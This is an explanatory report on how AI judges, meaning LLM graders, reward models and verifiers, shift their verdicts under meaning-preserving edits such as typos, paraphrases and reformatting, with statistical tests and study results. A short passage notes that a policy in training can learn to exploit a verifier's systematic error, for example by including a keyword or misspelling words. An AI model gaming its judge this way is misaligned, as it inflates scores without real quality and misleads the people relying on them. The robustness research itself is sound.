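# Directional shifts and random noise in AI judges when the wording changes but the meaning does not

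## AI judges and the edits they should ignore

An AI judge is any model or program that gives a text a score or a verdict, such as a mark out of six, a choice between two answers, or just "correct". The text may be a chatbot's answer, a pupil's essay, a social media post or computer code. People use AI judges mainly because human reading is slow and expensive. In Texas, where a computer gives most open-ended exam answers their first mark, the education agency estimates that scoring essays by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, as Menchaca reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026).

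A misspelled word, a reworded sentence or a few bullet points can change an AI judge's verdict on an answer even though the content is the same. Some of these edits cause random noise, raising one answer's score and lowering the next one's. Others cause directional shifts, moving most scores the same way over many answers. Both are errors, but they have very different effects when someone averages the scores, uses them to pick a winner or trains a model on them.

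### Three kinds of judge

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to score, compare or classify a text. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The prompt contains the text, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer for comparison. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes graders that take one item at a time from those that take a pair or a list. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists scores, labels, rankings, preferences and written assessments as possible outputs.

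A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one built from an existing chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, by adding a final layer that converts the model's internal state into a score. The paper treats this score as a proxy for the quality of the response. Such a reward model learns what to reward from examples and has no written criteria that a user could inspect or amend.

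A verifier marks a response right or wrong, usually as 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it matches a key. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by running a program on a set of tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that compare the response with a reference. Even the simplest of these can make mistakes when only the wording changes, since "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings of characters.

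The categories overlap because a model-based verifier can be an LLM grader with a right-or-wrong prompt, and *IRPM* (2026) describes a growing line of work that uses LLM graders as reward models. A weakness that researchers find when an LLM grader marks a benchmark may therefore also matter for training.

### Where judges work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. An LLM grader did at least part of the scoring in 17.1% of the benchmarks and all of it in 3.1%. Exact matching against an answer key, the most basic kind of verifier, appeared in 81.3%. Because the review stops at 2024, it probably understates how common LLM graders are now.

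*Challenges and Recommendations* provides a later count, from a search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as it stood in November 2025. The search found 650 papers whose title or abstract mentioned both language models and judging. Of these, 49 also concerned multilingual work or languages with little data, and a reading of those 49 showed that only 33 used an LLM to evaluate something. If the same share held for the rest, which is a guess, about 440 of the 650 papers would have used an LLM this way.

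In OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, for example, a grader's small verdicts add up to a score. Each response comes with a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each, and the grader marks each criterion as met or not met. A program then adds up the points for the criteria the response met, divides by the total of all the positive points, and clips the result to between 0 and 1 (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Suppose a response has three criteria, worth +10, +5 and −5, and meets the first and the last. It scores (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. If a typo led the grader to change its verdict on the last criterion alone, the score would double to 0.67.

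*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the same procedure to Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The model GPT-4.1 checked 3,474 overviews against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. At that volume, people can only check a sample. The researchers compared the grader with physicians on 3,000 other responses and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and equals 1 for a perfect match. So the grader and the physicians disagreed fairly often even on unedited responses.

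Schools use automated judges on a large scale. Texas introduced its automated scoring engine in December 2023, with humans reviewing a quarter of exam scores. Menchaca found that requests to rescore reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores after the latest round, but humans had given 42% of the scores that were raised, so a raised score is not by itself evidence that the engine made a mistake. Texas officials stress that the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT, but it is still a judge in the broad sense of a program that assigns a score to a text. In New Jersey, according to GovTech, an automated system was the only scorer for about 90% of student essays on the state tests in one year.

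*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) looks back on a year of AI judges at No More Marking, an assessment organisation that uses comparative judgement. The judge picks the better of two pieces of pupils' writing, and many such choices produce a ranking.

In content classification, the judge assigns a label instead of a mark. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing toolkit from the research organisation RAND, includes a task in which the judge answers yes or no to whether a response violates a safety policy. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels. One of its items describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina. The judge labels a response to that question by whether it points to the first employee, the second or neither. A response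 that points to either employee on so little evidence counts as biased.

Companies that run AI products have been slower to hand evaluation over to AI judges. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or piloted AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). In 74% of cases, the builders relied mainly on human evaluation, with LLM graders and other methods as a supplement.

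### How a score selects or trains a model

Judges do more than report on models. Developers also use them to decide which outputs a user gets and which habits a model acquires.

The judge in this role is often a reward model, and its training starts with comparisons. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then adjust the reward model so that the chosen response tends to get the higher number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, into a probability:

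$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A gap of zero between two responses' scores means people are equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences affect the predictions, so adding five points to every score doesn't change them. The textbook adds that developers can collect the comparisons from another AI system or a verifier instead of people.

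In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, and the judge gives three of them a score of 1 and the other five a score of 0. The average is 0.375, so each accepted answer is 0.625 above it and each rejected answer is 0.375 below. In Gupta and Joshi's version, the algorithm divides these differences by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread, here about 0.48), which gives roughly +1.29 and −0.77. Training then pushes the policy towards the accepted answers and away from the rejected ones. If all eight answers get the same score, the scores don't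 push the policy in either direction.

That calculation uses only the judge's mark, whether or not the answer is correct. Developers often restrain the policy by reducing its reward as its behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, as in the standard set-up that *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes.

Best-of-n is simpler and involves no training. A model generates n responses, the judge scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) treats this procedure as a policy and shows how to estimate how often its pick would beat a response from a reference model. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), best-of-n is also a common way to construct the pairs of better and worse responses from which reward models learn. One judge's errors can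 therefore end up in the data used to train another.

### Edits that leave the meaning alone

Take the question "Why does bread dough rise?" and four versions of one invented answer.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Yeast eats the sugars in the flour and releases carbon dioxide. Gluten traps the gas, so the dough rises. |
| With typos | Yeast eats teh sugars in the fluor and relases carbon dioxide. Gluten trpas the gas, so the dough rises. |
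| Paraphrased | Dough rises because gluten holds in the carbon dioxide that yeast gives off as it consumes the flour's sugars. |
| Reformatted | • Yeast eats the sugars in the flour and releases carbon dioxide. • Gluten traps the gas, so the dough rises. |

A judge deciding whether the explanation is correct should give all four versions the same mark. The last three are meaning-preserving edits of the first, which means they change nothing the judge has to assess.

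Researchers produce such edits in a few standard ways. For surface noise, Ryu and colleagues wrote rules that swap neighbouring letters, drop a letter or replace one with a letter from an adjacent key. Other rules respell words as people do in text messages ("because" becomes "bc") or remove punctuation and capitals. Dev and colleagues cover the other main types of edit. Their layout edits add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation without changing the words. Their paraphrases change the wording and sentence structure. They also make longer and shorter versions of a response. These length edits least clearly preserve meaning, because the longer version comes "with additional explanation", which a reader who wanted a helpful answer might fairly credit.

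Whether an edit counts as meaning-preserving depends on what the judge is assessing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts edits by whether they change the correct verdict. Making a sentence more formal doesn't change the correct verdict on whether a claim fits its evidence, but it may change the correct verdict on tone. The misspelled answer about bread deserves full marks in a biology quiz but might deserve fewer in a writing exam. This matters for the evidence from student essays, where the teacher may want bad spelling to lower the mark.

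The size of an edit does not show whether it changes the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues note that a whole paragraph can change without affecting the verdict, whereas two words can reverse it. Even a one-word edit can change the meaning, as from "some patients improved" to "all patients improved". Researchers therefore need to check that each edit is harmless, and not every study does this. Ryu and colleagues designed their rules never to add, remove or reorder content words, but they did not check each edited item. At their heaviest settings, some sentences are hard for a person to read.

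A judge has to ignore harmless edits, but its scores also have to change when the quality of an answer does. Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck on one reading, which is perfectly stable but doesn't measure the temperature. A judge that gave every answer four out of six would pass any test made up only of typos and paraphrases.

### A heavy scale and a wobbly one

The mean and the variance separate directional shifts from random noise in a judge's scores. The mean is the average score. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely the scores spread.

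Two kitchen scales each weigh the same bag of exactly 100 grams of flour five times. The first reads 102 every time, so its variance is zero, but it is always two grams heavy. The second reads 97, 104, 100, 98 and 101. Its mean is correct at 100, but its variance is 6, and a typical reading is off by about 2.4 grams. If the second scale's errors are independent, the average of a hundred readings would typically be within about a quarter of a gram of the true weight, while the first scale's average would still be 102.

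LLM graders' scores vary even when the text stays the same, because the graders generate their output partly by chance. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google advises teams to run the same item through a judge several times and calculate the variance of the scores. Consistent scores can still be wrong. The guidance also warns that judges can give too much weight to grammar and formatting, a bias that repeated runs on one text would not reveal.

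A directional shift is a change in scores whose average over many items is not zero. To find one, researchers have to compare a judge's scores on different versions of the same answers. Suppose a judge scores a hundred answers twice, once clean and once with typos. If fifty scores rise by a point and fifty fall by a point, every score has changed but the average is the same. If twenty fall by a point and eighty stay the same, fewer scores have changed but the average has dropped by 0.2, so only this second case is a directional shift.

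A directional shift is not always a worse fault than random noise. Someone who only wants the heaviest of ten bags loses nothing by using a kitchen scale that adds two grams to all of them. But if the scale adds two grams only to bags with a red label, a red-labelled bag can win without being the heaviest, and a supplier who notices will print more red labels. For AI judges, the questions are why some harmless edits push judgments one way, when random typing errors have no obvious direction, and when such a push matters more than random noise.

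## What makes a shift directional

Suppose an AI judge marks an answer, then marks it again after someone adds a few typos, and the mark goes up by ten. The typos might raise every answer's mark by ten, or they might raise this answer's mark and lower another's. The judge might also have given a different mark the second time without the typos. Researchers need to test many answers, and run the judge more than once on each, to tell these explanations apart.

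### Three parts of a score change

Let $d_{ir}$ be the edited score minus the original score for answer $i$ on run $r$. It splits into three parts:

$$d_{ir} = \mu + t_i + e_{ir}$$

The mean shift, $\mu$, is the average change over all answers. The item-specific shift, $t_i$, is the extra change that answer $i$ shows in every run, and it averages to zero across answers by definition. The run-to-run noise, $e_{ir}$, is the part of the change that varies from one run to the next. An edit causes a directional shift when $\mu$ is not zero.

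Here is an invented example with four answers, marked out of 100.

| Answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average change | Item-specific shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | +12 | +8 | +10 | +10 | +7 |
| B (short) | +9 | +13 | +8 | +10 | +7 |
| C (long) | −6 | −2 | −4 | −4 | −7 |
| D (long) | −5 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −7 |

The mean shift is +3. Someone with only the first run would see +12, +9, −6 and −5, and might attribute the spread to chance. The other runs show that the short answers gain and the long ones lose every time. If the edit also took three points off every answer, the mean shift would be zero and the average would show no problem, but short answers would still gain seven points and long ones would lose seven.

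The item-specific shift is therefore easy to mistake for noise. Only repeated runs can separate the two, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on measurement error in benchmarks, uses three runs per item. With one run, a study "cannot compute its own noise floor". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested how edits to questions affect the models that answer them, and ran each version once. It treats its estimate of sensitivity to wording as an upper bound, since some of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

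The three parts also behave differently as a study grows. With $N$ answers and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated mean shift is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NR}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the item-specific shifts and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the noise. More runs reduce only the second term, while more answers reduce both. Neither makes $\mu$ itself any smaller.

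In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) uses a larger version of this split, with separate terms for items, the wording of the judge's instructions, the choice of judge and repeated runs. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for 16.7%, and repeated runs for less than 0.5%. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others', and reading the cases when judges disagree about items.

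### Patterns that average out

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, define an unbiased judge with an equation. If an edit $\mathcal{T}$ preserves the content of an input $x$, then the expected score $s$ should stay the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\mathcal{T}(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

How strict the equation is depends on what the average covers. If it covers all the answers together, the judge in the table would pass once its mean shift reached zero. If the equation has to hold for each answer separately, averaged only over runs, the standard is much stricter because every item-specific shift has to be zero too.

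The same study shows that an average near zero can conceal much larger shifts in opposite directions. The researchers attached seven kinds of supposedly flattering cue to answers, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the cues raised scores by an average of about 0.07 points on a ten-point scale. But a note that the answer had been carefully revised raised scores by about 0.78 points, and the note about reviewers lowered them by about 0.46.

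Xu and colleagues also tried to predict which answers would lose a point or more when they attached an unflattering cue. They fed the judge's internal activations into a simple linear predictor and tested it on three benchmarks it had not seen. Given one answer that lost points and one that didn't, the predictor identified the one that lost points about 82% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A language model that saw only the text was right about 63% of the time. The losses were therefore far from random, though harder to predict without access to the judge's internals.

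An item-specific shift can also be repeatable without being predictable. A judge might respond to the exact string of characters in each answer, so that it always makes the same mistake on the same answer, with no pattern across answers. Repeated runs reveal that consistency, but only a test on new answers can show whether there is a pattern that someone could learn.

### Random, systematic and directional

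*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random and systematic errors for verifiers that mark answers 1 or 0. An error is random if its probability can depend on whether the answer is right but on nothing else about the question or answer. The usual model is a verifier that flips its mark with a probability that can differ between right and wrong answers but stays constant while a policy trains.

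A systematic error depends on the question and the answer. For example, a verifier might accept any wrong answer that contains a particular keyword. Its false positive rate can then rise during training, because the policy can learn to write the keyword. Egashira and colleagues defined the two kinds of error to compare their effects on training, and distinguished them by whether a policy could learn to trigger or avoid them.

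The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error similarly for instruments in general. It is the component of error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". This covers both the mean shift and a predictable item-specific shift, so an error can be systematic even if it averages zero across items.

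"Directional" and "systematic" overlap in meaning, but "directional" describes whether the average moves and "systematic" describes what the error depends on. The table below gives four invented cases in which someone added typos to every answer in a pool.

| What the judge does after the edit | Does the average move? | Does the error depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a random tenth of the wrong answers | Yes | No |
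| Accepts wrong answers that contain "therefore" | Yes | Yes |
| Raises short answers and lowers long ones equally | No | Yes |
| Flips equal numbers of verdicts each way at random | No | No |

The same judge can make random errors in one setting and systematic errors in another. Typos are a property of the text, but in the case of the random tenth every answer has them, so they don't distinguish one answer from another. If only half the answers had typos, those answers would be more likely to pass wrongly. The error would then be systematic across the mixed pool, and a policy could learn to misspell.

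### Why the flip rate hides direction

The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after an edit, is probably the most natural measure to report for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, but it doesn't show whether each change was from yes to no or from no to yes.

Take 1,000 social media posts, of which a judge flags 300 as abusive. Someone adds typos to all of them and 40 verdicts flip.

| | Balanced flips | One-sided flips |
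|---|---|---|
| Not flagged → flagged | 20 | 38 |
| Flagged → not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Flip rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Share flagged before | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Share flagged after | 30.0% | 33.6% |

If $a$ of $N$ verdicts flip to flagged and $b$ flip to not flagged, the flip rate is $(a+b)/N$ and the share flagged changes by $(a-b)/N$. With a 4% flip rate, the share can move by at most four percentage points in either direction, but the flip rate doesn't determine where in that range the change falls.

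The change in the share flagged can't replace the flip rate, though. When the flips balance, the total is still right, but 20 people now have a flag on an innocent-looking post that the judge had previously let through. That is acceptable if a platform only wants to know how much abuse it hosts, but not if it deletes flagged posts. Anyone reporting a judge's sensitivity to an edit should give both counts, $a$ and $b$, so that readers can work out everything else.

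### How to test for direction

Comparing each edited answer with its own original makes small shifts much easier to detect. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, answers differ a lot in quality, and comparing scores on the same item removes much of that variation. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across answers, and an edit raises an answer's score by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If we compare 100 originals with edited versions of 100 other answers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2, as large as the effect. Pairing 100 originals with their own edited versions reduces it to 0.05, a quarter of the effect.

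The test for verdicts compares flips to tosses of a fair coin. If an edit doesn't push verdicts in either direction, each flip is equally likely to go up or down. The chance that 40 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 38 to 2, in either direction, is about 1.5 in a billion. For 26 to 14 the chance is 8%, so that split could easily be luck, while 27 to 13 just passes the usual 5% threshold. This is the two-sided binomial test, and the exact version of McNemar's test for paired verdicts works the same way. It uses only the verdicts that flipped.

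Scores need a test that also takes account of the size of each change. *Judging a Review by its Cover* is a good model. Its researchers took 674 peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on each other's papers, and paired them with 4,044 rewrites by language models that kept the judgments and changed the wording. They then scored every version with 29 prompts for LLM graders, which the paper calls metrics, covering qualities such as fairness and depth of analysis. For each metric they ran two tests:

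- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises and falls balance. A failure to balance is evidence of a shift.
- An equivalence test asks whether the data can rule out a mean shift larger than some margin. Passing it is evidence that any shift is too small to matter.

The equivalence test is necessary because a study that is too small can miss a shift. If only four verdicts flip and three of them go up, the binomial test will not detect a shift, but this is little evidence that the judge is even-handed. With both tests, the result for a metric can be a shift that matters, a shift too small to matter, no sign of a shift with good evidence of stability, or no clear result.

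Twenty-three of the 29 metrics shifted and seven passed the equivalence test. One metric did both, because its scores rose by only 0.012 points but too consistently to be chance. Rewriting raised the average score for comprehensiveness by 0.38 points out of 5 but lowered a score for analytical depth by 1.19 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The depth metric compares each review with one written by a human, and the researchers suspect that rewriting made the reviews look less like the human ones. So the direction of a shift depends on the judge and its instructions as well as on the edit.

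The study sets its equivalence margin at a fifth of the standard deviation of the score changes, so the test becomes easier to pass as the changes vary more. One metric counts the insights in a review. Its changes had a standard deviation of 5.3 insights, so a mean shift of up to about one insight would count as negligible, and the metric passed with an average fall of 0.36. Individual reviews could still gain or lose several insights after a rewrite, so passing an equivalence test on the mean does not show that item-specific shifts are small. Neither test checks whether those shifts follow a pattern.

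The study treats its 4,044 rewrites as independent observations, but they come from 674 reviews, about six per review. The largest shifts would easily hold up if rewrites of the same review were grouped together, but some of the smaller ones might not.

Templates cause the same problem. Suppose the 1,000 posts in the earlier example come from 25 sentence patterns with 40 different names in each. If one pattern produced 36 of the 38 upward flips, the test result would mostly reflect that one pattern. Counting by pattern avoids this. If upward flips outnumber downward ones in 20 patterns, downward flips outnumber upward ones in one, and four are tied, a coin-toss test on the 21 untied patterns gives a probability of about 1 in 50,000 that a split at least this uneven would occur if both directions were equally likely.

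A program that adds typos chooses the words at random, so researchers should repeat the test with several random seeds in case one draw was unusual. Ryu and colleagues, for example, re-ran one condition of their typo study with new seeds. They also counted flips by question because their 3,822 items came from only 42 questions.

For the judges they ran themselves, they removed run-to-run noise with greedy decoding, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word or word fragment. But a judge that gives "biased" a 51% probability will then answer "biased" every time, and a tiny edit that lowers the probability to 49% will produce a flip that looks the same as one caused by a large change in probability. Messing points out more generally that greedy decoding hides a model's uncertainty without removing it, and cites a study in which accuracy still varied between runs because of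 differences in computing infrastructure.

### Does the edit really leave quality alone?

All of these tests assume that the edited answer deserves the same score as the original. If it doesn't, the judge might be right to change the score.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a robustness test for reward models, discusses adding ten quotation marks to each side of a response. The meaning stays the same, but the response looks worse, and a judge could reasonably lower its score for style. The test therefore edits both the better and the worse response to a prompt and checks whether the judge still prefers the same one. If the quotation marks make both responses equally ugly, the ranking should not change, even if the individual scores do.

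This is a good argument, but only if the change affects every answer equally. Typos can make a three-word answer unreadable, while a long answer with the same proportion of misspelled words may still be clear from context, so a ranking might change for a good reason. Comparing rankings also misses a shift in the mean, so a judge that took two points off everything with quotation marks would still pass. A thorough study would therefore use both the ranking test, to detect differences between items, and the paired mean, to detect the shift they share.

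The other approach is to ask people. Romanou and colleagues count an edit to a question as meaning-preserving if it doesn't change the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it. An LLM grader checked 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and edit. For the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples per combination. Overall, 99.8% of cases kept all the crucial information. This result is reassuring for questions with a fixed answer, but the criterion would be too weak for a judge of writing quality.

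Annotators compared 50 peer reviews with their rewrites, with two people judging each pair. In 94% of their judgments, the two versions would give an author equivalent feedback. If the other 6% of rewrites did change something, they could not alone explain the average rise of 0.38 points in comprehensiveness, because each would have to gain more than six points on a five-point scale. They could easily explain the rise of 0.012 points. It is harder to rule out that nearly all the rewrites were slightly clearer, in a way that annotators would overlook when asked about equivalent feedback but that might legitimately affect a score for constructiveness.

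### An offset shared by every answer

An edit that adds exactly 0.3 points to every answer's score causes a directional shift by definition, but the shift cancels out when the scores are only used for comparison. It also cancels out in training because each response stays the same distance above or below its group's average.

The offset matters when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. If answers need 4 points to pass, an offset of 0.3 lets an answer that deserved 3.8 pass with 4.1. The offset also matters near the end of a scale. On a scale that stops at 6, an answer at 5.9 can gain only 0.1, while a weaker answer can gain more. The gap between them shrinks, and part of the common shift becomes item-specific.

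### When the judge itself is replaced

Scores can also shift when a new version of the judge scores the same text. The same split applies, with $d_{ir}$ now the new version's score minus the old version's.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored research proposals with old and new versions of three open-weight models. They distinguish three things that can change:

- the *origin*, if the new judge is more lenient or stricter across the board;
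- the *order*, if it weighs the criteria differently and some proposals change places;
- the *resolution*, if it stops telling proposals apart.

Changing the judge from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 mostly shifted scores by a constant amount. Over 220 proposals, the new judge was more lenient by a third of a standard deviation, with greater leniency toward weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

On average, Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, and the confidence interval included zero. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. To check whether these differences were noise, the researchers scored all the proposals again with both versions. The change on each proposal in one pass correlated at 0.81 with the change in the other, and features such as length and human reviewers'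 ratings explained 46% of the variation. Gemma's scores therefore shifted substantially on individual proposals, in a repeatable and partly predictable way, even though the average shift was close to zero. For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so most of the variation between proposals was probably noise.

Repeated scoring also gives a baseline for changes in ranking. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Tau was 0.70 between repeated rankings by Gemma 3 and 0.82 between repeated rankings by Gemma 4, but only 0.51 between the two versions' rankings. At least some of this reordering was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores tracked human reviewers' ratings of soundness most closely of the six models.

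Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. Its average had moved towards leniency by 0.45 standard deviations, but that shift means little when nearly every proposal gets the same score. The loss of spread depended partly on wording. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the scoring instructions, the standard deviation of its scores on a smaller test set rose from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94.

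A change of origin calls for recalibration, meaning a rule that converts old scores to new ones. Proposals that have changed places need rescoring, because two proposals with the same old score may have different new ones, and no conversion rule can reproduce that difference. A judge that gives everything the same mark should not be used. The direction of a change of origin is hard to predict. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, while DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its cheaper "flash" model by 0.42 on the smaller test set.

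Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured accuracy instead of scores. They compared neighbouring models in two series, Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and MiniMax from M2 to M2.7, on four sets of human-labelled judgments. After a correction for 18 tests, only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to 4B reliably changed accuracy, and only on two of the four sets. But the study used McNemar's test, which detects only a net change in accuracy. If a new judge fixes 50 of the old one's mistakes and makes 50 new ones, the test shows no difference, even though 100 verdicts have changed.

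### When the sign gives a bound

A directional shift can be useful if its sign is known. Suppose typos only push a judge towards flagging posts. If it flags 33.6% of a set of misspelled posts, then 33.6% is an upper bound on the share it would flag with the spelling corrected, even if the size of the shift is unknown.

This is a bound on what the same judge would do with clean text. The true share of abusive posts is another matter, since the judge may also be wrong about clean text. If $p$ is the true share, the share the judge flags is, on average,

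$$m = p(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - p)\,\text{FPR}$$

where FPR is the false positive rate, here the share of harmless posts it flags, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of abusive posts it misses. If the judge never misses an abusive post, $m$ can't be lower than $p$, so it is an upper bound. If it never flags a harmless post, $m$ is a lower bound. For example, a grader with orders to flag false claims about a certain drug may pass a response that discusses the wrong drug entirely, because the response makes no claims about the right one. If it makes no mistakes in the other direction, the failure rate it reports is a lower bound on the share of responses that fail the user.

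Most judges make both kinds of mistake, so whether they overestimate or underestimate depends on how common the thing they are measuring is. A judge with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% flags 22% of posts when 20% are abusive, but only 47.5% when 50% are. The two errors balance when a third of the posts are abusive. A researcher who checked this judge on a forum with little abuse and concluded that it always overestimates would be wrong about forums where more than a third of the posts are abusive.

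Bounds also may not show which of two groups has the higher rate. If the true rate is at most 34% on one forum and at most 30% on another, either forum could have the higher rate. To rank them, a researcher needs to know how much the shift differs between them. It might differ, for example, because people on one forum make more typos.

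## How typos and informal spelling move verdicts

In some experiments, nearly all the mistakes that random typos caused in AI judges' verdicts went in the same direction, even though the typos were added to good and bad texts alike. The direction depended on the task, and the size of the effect varied greatly between judges.

### From "neutral" to "biased"

Ryu and colleagues report the most lopsided result. Their judges decided whether a response about two people pointed to one of them, which counted as biased, or to neither. The 42 questions invited stereotypes in seven categories, including religion, disability and age, and each came with 91 pairs of names.

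Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote the responses. A separate model labelled half of them neutral, so many verdicts could flip in either direction. GPT's and Gemma's responses were less suitable, because 98% of GPT's took a side and 89% of Gemma's were neutral.

The researchers then made noisy versions of each response, using five kinds of noise:

- typos;
- informal spelling, with stretched vowels and fillers such as "idk";
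- missing punctuation and capitals;
- a colloquial variant of the informal spelling, with fillers from other varieties of English;
- a combination of typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation.

An intensity setting between 0.1 and 1 controls how often the program tries to alter a word or punctuation mark. At 0.3, the typo program altered 27% of the words. Ryu and colleagues treat this level as realistic because roughly a quarter of the words in real text messages have nonstandard spellings. Many of those spellings are presumably deliberate, like "u" for "you", so a setting of 0.3 probably produces more typos than most people make.

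The table shows what typos at this intensity did to four judges. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts.

| Judge | Neutral → biased | Biased → neutral | Labelled biased, clean | Labelled biased, with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 44.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 43.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 50.2% | 50.4% |

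GPT-5.4's split shows no sign of a directional shift, since a fair coin tossed 54 times would give a split at least this uneven about half the time. The other three splits are far more uneven than a fair coin would plausibly produce.

Llama started with more neutral verdicts than biased ones, but this explains very little of why its flips went mostly from neutral to biased. A fair coin may be the wrong comparison for such a judge, because it has more neutral verdicts that can flip. On clean text, Llama labelled about 2,114 responses (55.3%) neutral and about 1,708 biased. If every verdict had been equally likely to flip, about 134 of its 242 flips would have been from neutral to biased and about 108 from biased to neutral. Instead, 11.4% of its neutral verdicts became biased and only 0.1% of its biased verdicts became neutral.

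The labels are also lopsided, because two of the three count as biased. If typos made a judge pick a label at random for some responses, a neutral verdict would become biased two times out of three, while a biased verdict would become neutral only one time out of three. With Gemma's starting verdicts, 40 flips would split into about 29 towards "biased" and 11 towards "neutral", so random labelling is enough to explain its actual split of 31 to 9. Qwen and Llama moved towards "biased" more than random labelling would predict. Qwen's flips split 112 to 20 instead of about 95 to 37, and Llama's split 240 to 2 instead of about 172 to 70.

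### Does the result hold up?

Combining the types of noise made the two fragile judges' verdict changes more lopsided. At intensity 0.3, Llama switched from neutral to biased 288 times and never from biased to neutral, and Qwen's split was 178 to 19. Gemma's split was 36 to 22 and GPT-5.4's was 28 to 38, and neither differs reliably from an even split. However, the combination alters more text, 47% of the words compared with 27% for typos alone.

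Llama's count of zero flips from biased to neutral was partly luck. With three other random seeds, the combined noise turned between 253 and 288 neutral verdicts into biased ones, and three or four biased verdicts into neutral ones. The shift was spread across nearly all the questions for Llama and Qwen. Flips to biased outnumbered flips to neutral on 41 of the 42 questions for Llama, with one tie. For Qwen, they were more common on 39 questions and less common on one, with two ties. For Gemma, they were more common on 14 questions and less common on six, with 22 ties, which is weak evidence of a shift.

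The study tested 100 combinations of judge, noise type and intensity. Flips to neutral outnumbered flips to biased in only eight of them, six with GPT-5.4 and two with Gemma, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Stronger noise caused more flips but did not reverse their direction. With typos at full intensity, Llama flipped 403 verdicts to biased and 8 to neutral.

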